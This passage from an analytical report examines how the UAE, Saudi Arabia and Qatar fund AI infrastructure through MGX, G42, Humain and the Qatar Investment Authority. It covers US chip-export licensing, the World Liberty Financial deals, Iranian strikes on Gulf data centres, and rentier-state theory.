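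MGX also buys data centres. In July 2026 MGX, BlackRock and other partners completed their purchase of the American operator Aligned Data Centers, at a valuation of $40 billion including debt, and committed another $5 billion (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). By September a partnership backed by MGX and BlackRock was in exclusive talks over data centres in Australia, Japan and Malaysia worth up to $25 billion (Warner, 2026, *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific*). These look like deals any infrastructure fund might make.

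In France the political terms favour the host. Varghese reports that MGX plans a campus of up to 3 gigawatts with two French partners, the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, and that Mistral will get priority access. Abu Dhabi's fund will therefore help pay for compute that another country's national champion can use first.

MGX's political purpose is clearest in the United States, where it co-founded Stargate, the OpenAI-led project to build AI data centres. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article published by The Straits Times, reports that the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites and cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips. This was a bargain between governments, and there is no sign that Abu Dhabi could have got the chips just by owning shares in the companies that use them.

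### Two years from Huawei to Nvidia

G42 began moving away from China in late 2023. It had worked with Chinese companies in its early years, and US officials feared that advanced chips sent to Abu Dhabi might benefit China. After secret talks with the US Commerce Department, G42 removed Huawei equipment from its data centres and gave up its Chinese holdings, including its ByteDance shares. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Powers calls the break partial because the UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

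These concessions did not bring the chips straight away. Alexander writes that the Biden administration apparently allowed only mid-range chips, for Microsoft's own data centres in the UAE. In January 2025 the administration issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips worldwide. President Trump withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect, and flew to the Gulf the same week.

The US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by a consortium led by G42. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The first export licences for G42 came in November 2025 and covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 2 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the server, 35,000 processors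 would draw about 70 megawatts, or 140 if the limit refers to the paired units in which Nvidia sells them. Both figures are less than 3% of the campus's planned capacity.

The licences also come with conditions. According to Alexander, American companies must operate the data centres that house the chips. The US rule of November 2026 on serving Chinese companies also limits which customers those data centres can accept.

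### World Liberty Financial

While the UAE was negotiating for chips, people and companies connected to Tahnoon were doing business with the Trump family. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment vehicle backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The parties signed the deal days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities.

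In a separate transaction, MGX agreed in March 2025 to invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, for a minority stake. World Liberty's co-founder Zach Witkoff, whose father Steve is Trump's Middle East envoy, announced on 1 May that MGX would pay in USD1. This is World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. Powers writes that the $2 billion went to World Liberty, but Binance received it. World Liberty gained because a stablecoin's issuer invests the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion earns $80 million a year until the holder redeems the tokens.

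Trump unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi two weeks after Witkoff's announcement. Both governments deny that the dealings influenced the decision on chips. The timing is suspicious, but the administration had other reasons to approve exports. Nvidia wanted the sales, and American AI companies wanted the Gulf's money and electricity. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, received its licence in the same month as G42, although it had no known stake in World Liberty. That comparison is less reassuring because the Saudi sovereign wealth fund had put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner.

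The response in Congress came mostly from Democrats, who were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas. In May 2025 they held up a bill to regulate stablecoins, partly over the Binance deal, but it became law in July without a ban on the president's family profiting from them. In June the Senate rejected Senator Chris Murphy's attempt to block arms sales to the UAE and Qatar. After the Journal's report, Representative Ro Khanna opened an inquiry into World Liberty, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the Treasury to consider a national security review of the stake.

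The purchase also shows why it matters whether money belongs to the state or to the ruling family. If Tahnoon bought the stake as a private investor, any profit is his, while the chips went to a company that the UAE treats as a national asset. If he bought it for the state, a foreign government owned nearly half of a company belonging to the US president's family.

### The campus under fire

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected. A mid-November press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), described them as "supposed to be live this year". As of early December, there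 was no report that the cluster was running.

At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At the end of 2024, the Gulf's six monarchies had about 1 gigawatt of data centres built or under construction, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. About 40% of that capacity was in the UAE.

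On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at all six Gulf monarchies within hours. The next day a drone hit an Amazon Web Services data centre in Dubai, which Alexander calls the first military attack on a large cloud provider. By the end of March, attacks had damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Banks and payment services lost access to their systems, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Its services in the region were still disrupted in September.

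Iran justified the strikes by claiming that the US military ran intelligence systems on Amazon's servers. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that gave the location of Stargate UAE, near an air base that hosts American troops, and warned that the site was a potential target. The American operators that Abu Dhabi had to accept to get the chips had also given Iran a reason to attack.

The Straits Times reports that the UAE began redrawing the plan soon after the first attacks. The first gigawatt will probably go ahead on the original site with added protection. Officials are likely to spread the other four across the country, and they are considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for military data, and interceptors against drones and missiles. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Ma's *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer* reports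 that the UAE's foreign ministry has said its investment plans have not changed.

State backing probably helps here, since a government committed to the campus can supply air defences and bear costs that might deter a private developer, but it can't make foreign customers feel safe.

### Subordinate partner or rising power?

Powers sees the chip deals as a continuation of the Gulf monarchies' long service to American power. Since the 1970s they have priced oil in dollars and invested the proceeds in American markets. Gulf investors rescued Citicorp in 1991 and its successor, Citigroup, in the 2008 crisis. More recently they have financed Silicon Valley, but they got little technology in return until the latest deals. Powers thinks the rulers expect the United States to protect their thrones, and calls Gulf investment in AI "protection money". The war suggests to him that they overpaid. He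 also warns that the most advanced chips may be outdated within five to seven years, and that the Gulf's AI companies struggle to find skilled staff even at very high salaries.

Alexander finds that the Gulf has much of what AI developers need. Its sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion. Electricity is cheap, and the Abu Dhabi company Masdar is building a 5.2-gigawatt solar plant with enormous batteries that will mainly supply data centres. People in many American towns organise against new data centres, but nobody in the Gulf does, partly because political protest is rare there. Rulers can decide quickly, although he admits that relying on a few royals has also led to wasted money and sudden reversals. He finished the paper just before the war, then added a section on it, which concludes that the wealthier states' reserves far exceed any likely loss of revenue. Three weeks into the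 fighting, MGX confirmed that it would join OpenAI's funding round.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since Alexander mostly explains why the Gulf can build data centres and Powers asks who sets the terms. Powers is persuasive on the terms, but he attributes too much power to the technology companies. They needed the Gulf. Amodei gave up a stated principle for its capital, and Nvidia was eager to sell. The US government, not the companies, made G42 wait two years for its chips, and then licensed a small fraction of what the campus would need.

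Nvidia's lead over Chinese chipmakers will largely determine how long that dependence lasts. Washington once tried to make the UAE drop Huawei from its 5G networks as a condition of selling it F-35 fighter jets, but failed because Huawei's equipment was cheaper than its rivals' and about as good. But G42 gave up Huawei's AI chips because no Chinese chip came close to Nvidia's. If that changes, Abu Dhabi will have a second supplier, and Washington will find it harder to attach conditions to chip exports.

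## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: Humain and the Qatar Investment Authority

Saudi Arabia and Qatar both pay for AI with oil and gas income. Saudi Arabia has set up a state company, Humain, to build data centres in the kingdom, while Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), has mostly bought small stakes in foreign AI companies. But Humain has also bought American shares, and QIA now has an infrastructure company of its own.

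### How PIF put Humain together

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. The company belonged to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) names the crown prince, who is also prime minister, as chairman of both the fund and the company. The decision-maker is therefore easier to identify in Saudi Arabia than in Abu Dhabi.

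Humain started with projects that other state bodies had begun. It took over ALLaM, an Arabic language model, from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which regulates and promotes AI, as Alexander reports. PIF also transferred an AI company it had created in 2021. Humain later absorbed the AI unit of Saudi Aramco, the national oil company. Aramco and PIF had signed only a preliminary term sheet by October 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*, and they announced the completed deal in November 2026, although Semafor had reported in August 2025 that Humain had already absorbed the unit. Aramco now owns 49% of Humain and PIF owns 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash in 2026, plus computing and digital assets, as Abdel Azim (2026) reports in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*.

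The deal moved part of the cost from one state balance sheet to another. The government owns about 81.5% of Aramco, and PIF and its subsidiaries own another 16%, so Aramco's private shareholders indirectly hold only about 1% of Humain.

### Gigawatts announced, megawatts financed

Humain aims to have 6.6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2034, which Powers, in *Phenomenal World*, puts at 6% to 7% of the world's AI workload. Its 2030 target was 1.9 gigawatts in September 2026, according to Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, and had risen to 3 gigawatts by November.

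In November 2025 Humain and Nvidia agreed that Humain could buy up to 600,000 processors over three years. Nvidia still needs the US government's permission to ship them to Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued the same month, allowed Humain the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, the same number as G42. Humain may use some of the 600,000 in American data centres, where they would need no export licence. But its plan with Amazon for an "AI Zone" in Riyadh involves 150,000 chips, more than four times the licensed number. Fortune (2025) reported that plan and another for a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer.

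A smaller order in October 2026 gives a better idea of the pace. Humain and Nvidia plan to add up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 processors, from late 2026 into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The processor estimates in the table use the ratio from this order, about 3.1 kilowatts per processor.

Lenders have committed to even less. In January 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund and Humain announced a framework for up to $1.2 billion, enough for 250 megawatts. The first loan agreements came only in November and totalled $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), though Alexander counts the framework as money provided. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the loans provide up to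 $293 million for processors and $373 million for substations and power lines.

| Stage | Humain in late 2026 | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Targets for 2030 and 2034 | 3,000 MW, then 6,600 MW |
| Agreed with Nvidia | Up to 600,000 processors, some for US sites | About 1,900 MW |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 processors | About 110 MW |
| Financed by the November loans | Processors | About 25 MW |
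| | Grid connections | Up to 1,000 MW |
| Under construction | First part of a campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 MW |
| Running | Humain publishes no current figure | All Saudi data centres together had 467 MW in early 2026 |

Besides the loans, Humain has funding from PIF, which has paid for most of its growth so far, and cash from Aramco that isn't tied to any one site. But at Alexander's estimate of $10 billion to $20 billion or more per gigawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost at least $30 billion, more than ten times what Aramco is putting in this year.

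Construction has also been slow. In August 2025, Humain expected to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts of capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). In October 2026, it was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, possibly separate from the one planned earlier, at an estimated cost of $1 billion (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that work on the Oxagon campus had begun by September 2026.

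The large grid loan may simply reflect that the kingdom can build a substation without anyone else's approval, though Nexithon Technologies reads it as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. The kingdom needs Washington's approval for the processors. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted export category, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, but Saudi Arabia has no such status. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. If he is right, state ownership makes it harder to get chips, and selling 49% to another state company won't have helped. Aramco has also run models from China's DeepSeek in its Dammam data centres, which may concern Washington.

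### What $3 billion of xAI bought

Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder, but by Alexander's figures it held 1.2%. SpaceX then took over xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at about $1 trillion. This reduced Humain's holding to roughly 0.24% of the combined company, far too little to influence how xAI trains or sells its models.

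xAI is a prospective tenant of Humain, although the two companies announced the 500-megawatt data centre before Humain bought its xAI shares. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that a planned $10 billion venture fund will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," he said. This condition brings the state customers or jobs in addition to any financial return, but it also makes demand harder to judge. A start-up that spends part of Humain's investment on Humain's computing adds to the company's sales, but might never have chosen Saudi Arabia without the investment.

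### Qatar's stakes and its new infrastructure company

QIA invested in xAI in late 2024 at a valuation of $50 billion and joined the same January 2026 round as MGX. It was a "significant investor" in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 and bought more in the $65 billion round of May 2026, as Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports. QIA doesn't publish the size of these stakes. Alexander finds that Gulf funds usually get between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars' worth of shares in such rounds. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, $3 billion would have bought about 0.3%.

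QIA has no publicly known board seat at either company. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial interest in the company has the power to elect most of the directors, so a small shareholder couldn't choose them even with full voting rights. QIA's influence probably comes from the money it might invest next, which is the soft power Amodei acknowledged in his memo. QIA also gets access to AI companies, and in February 2026 it brought about 45 leading ones together with Gulf investors in Doha. The message afterwards was that Silicon Valley now regards the funds as active partners, although companies looking for money have every reason to tell investors that.

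In December 2025 QIA launched a subsidiary, Qai, to build AI infrastructure. Qai and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for Qatar. Alexander thinks this implies several gigawatts, but by his own cost estimate it would pay for one or two. Ten months later La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026) still described the $20 billion as money to be invested. In November MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reported that the venture will help finance a data centre of more than 1 gigawatt at Drax power station in northern England. Owning part of a data centre may bring more control than a 0.3% stake in an AI developer, although Britain could still overrule the owners by law.

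### Oil income without taxpayers

Rentier-state theory helps explain why the two countries use similar income so differently, which the label "state capitalist" does not. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy set out the modern version in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed it for Arab countries in *The Rentier State* (1987). A rentier state relies largely on income from abroad, usually from oil or gas, that goes straight to the government. Because the government depends less on taxes, it has less need to bargain with taxpayers over spending. It keeps their support with public jobs, cheap fuel and free services.

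Qatar has a few hundred thousand citizens, while Saudi Arabia has about 19 million. Qatar can look after its citizens and still have money left to invest abroad. Saudi Arabia has much less oil income per citizen, so it has a stronger reason to build new industries at home. Data centres need few workers once they are running, so they make more sense as a new way to export cheap energy than as a source of jobs. In August 2025 only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor.

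Rentier state theory is weaker on taxes. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15% in 2020. By 2024 about 40% of government revenue came from sources other than oil, but Saudis still had no elected parliament to approve the budget. Rentier income helps explain why Gulf rulers have so much money and why so few people can refuse them. It doesn't show whether they will spend the money well, and many writers in this tradition expected them to run companies badly.

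Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, challenged that expectation in *Defying the Resource Curse* (2010). Several Gulf state companies, including the Saudi petrochemicals producer SABIC, were profitable and well managed. Hertog argued that two conditions made this possible. These countries had no history of populist mobilisation, which elsewhere had turned state companies into employers of last resort. Their rulers were free enough from parliaments and interest groups to protect a company from the ordinary bureaucracy, hire capable managers and tell them to make a profit. Oil money helped, because rulers could hand out jobs in the ministries without interfering in the company. State companies did worse in Kuwait, where rulers faced an assertive parliament at the time.

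Progress in AI partly fits this. Alexander notes that Kuwait has fallen far behind despite having similar resources, although he blames its leaders' lack of attention. Parliament can't have caused any delay since May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parliamentary life for up to four years. Humain has much of what SABIC had, including cheap energy, foreign partners and a ruler's protection. Amin came from Aramco, the best-known of the kingdom's efficient state companies. But a ruler who shields managers from the bureaucracy can also give them impossible targets. Humain raised its 2030 goal by more than half in the same autumn that it signed a loan for 25 megawatts of processors. A better test of its independence would be whether Amin can postpone a project that the crown prince has announced.

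### Do politicians make worse investors?

Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied that problem in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013). They collected 2,662 direct investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007, and compared funds with and without politicians in their governance, and funds with and without outside managers.

Funds with politicians involved were much more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries with high share prices relative to profits, and those ratios fell over the following year. If an industry's ratio falls from 30 to 24, for example, its shares lose a fifth of their value unless profits grow. Funds with outside managers tended to buy into industries with lower ratios, which then rose.

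The study shows an association, and politicians may not be the cause. A government that wants a fund to develop the local economy will probably both put ministers on its board and tell it to invest locally. The price measure covers whole industries rather than what a fund paid for a particular company, and it leaves out benefits such as a new power line that other businesses use. A year is also a short time to judge a factory.

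Humain fits the finding on home investment very closely, because its chairman is the prime minister and it was created to build in Saudi Arabia. Nobody can yet apply the price test, because Humain has no listed shares and its main assets don't exist yet.

QIA is a worse fit. Its chairman since 2023, Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed Al Thani, is a member of the ruling family and governor of the central bank, but its AI money has gone mainly abroad. It also didn't obviously overpay for its stake in Anthropic, which it bought into at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025 and again at $965 billion in May 2026. However, one successful purchase during a boom can't overturn a pattern across thousands of deals, and the second purchase was at the higher price. QIA also has large domestic holdings. In September 2026 it moved more than 40 domestic companies into a division called Doha Investment, as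 Sergie (2026) reports in *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio*. That may make it easier to see whether QIA applies different standards at home.

### Competing bills and a war

PIF's $900 billion is mostly in companies, land and buildings that it can't quickly turn into cash. The fund is also paying for NEOM, the new region on the Red Sea that includes Oxagon, and Saudi Arabia has to prepare for Expo 2030 and the 2034 football World Cup. An adviser told Hancock that PIF has instructed its companies to rely less on state money. Humain wants to raise a $2.5 billion data centre fund from local and foreign investors and to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. The adviser pointed out that Humain would then be asking the public to invest before it had done most of its construction spending.

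Bringing in Aramco as a shareholder eases the pressure on PIF but ties Humain more closely to oil, because both of its shareholders have less to spend when oil income falls. Aramco cut its dividends from about $124 billion in 2024 to about $85 billion in 2025, and nearly all of that money goes to the government and PIF.

The war with Iran affected the two states differently because of geography. Saudi Arabia can pump up to about 7 million barrels of oil a day across the country to the Red Sea, avoiding the Strait of Hormuz, but Qatar's gas tankers have to pass through the strait. Iran also hit Qatar's gas plants. In March 2026 the head of QatarEnergy, the state gas company, told Reuters that the damage had removed 17% of the country's export capacity for three to five years. He put the loss at about $20 billion a year, which is as much as the whole Brookfield venture.

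QIA can keep investing for a while without new gas income by using dividends and selling assets. Its chief executive said in October that it was maintaining its investment pace (Varghese 2026, *QIA maintains investment pace, looks at long-term opportunities, says CEO*), and the Anthropic purchase in May supports his statement. Alexander thinks that a long period of high oil prices could even leave some Gulf states better off. Saudi Arabia is more likely than Qatar to benefit because it has another way to export its oil. Humain says its timetable has not changed.

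Humain also has to find foreign customers for computers within range of Iranian missiles. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October expansion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If foreign customers stay away, Saudi ministries and companies could use some of the capacity, and Aramco plans to use Humain's services in its oil and gas operations. Those sales would give the kingdom a domestic service but no new export.

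The engineers are largely foreign too. In an index that Alexander cites, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have the highest shares of migrants in their AI workforces. Late in 2025, more than three times as many skilled workers were moving to Saudi Arabia as were leaving. Those figures predate the war. Saudi Arabia has put more than a million citizens through a basic AI programme, but a short course won't prepare them to replace the people who build and run large computing clusters.
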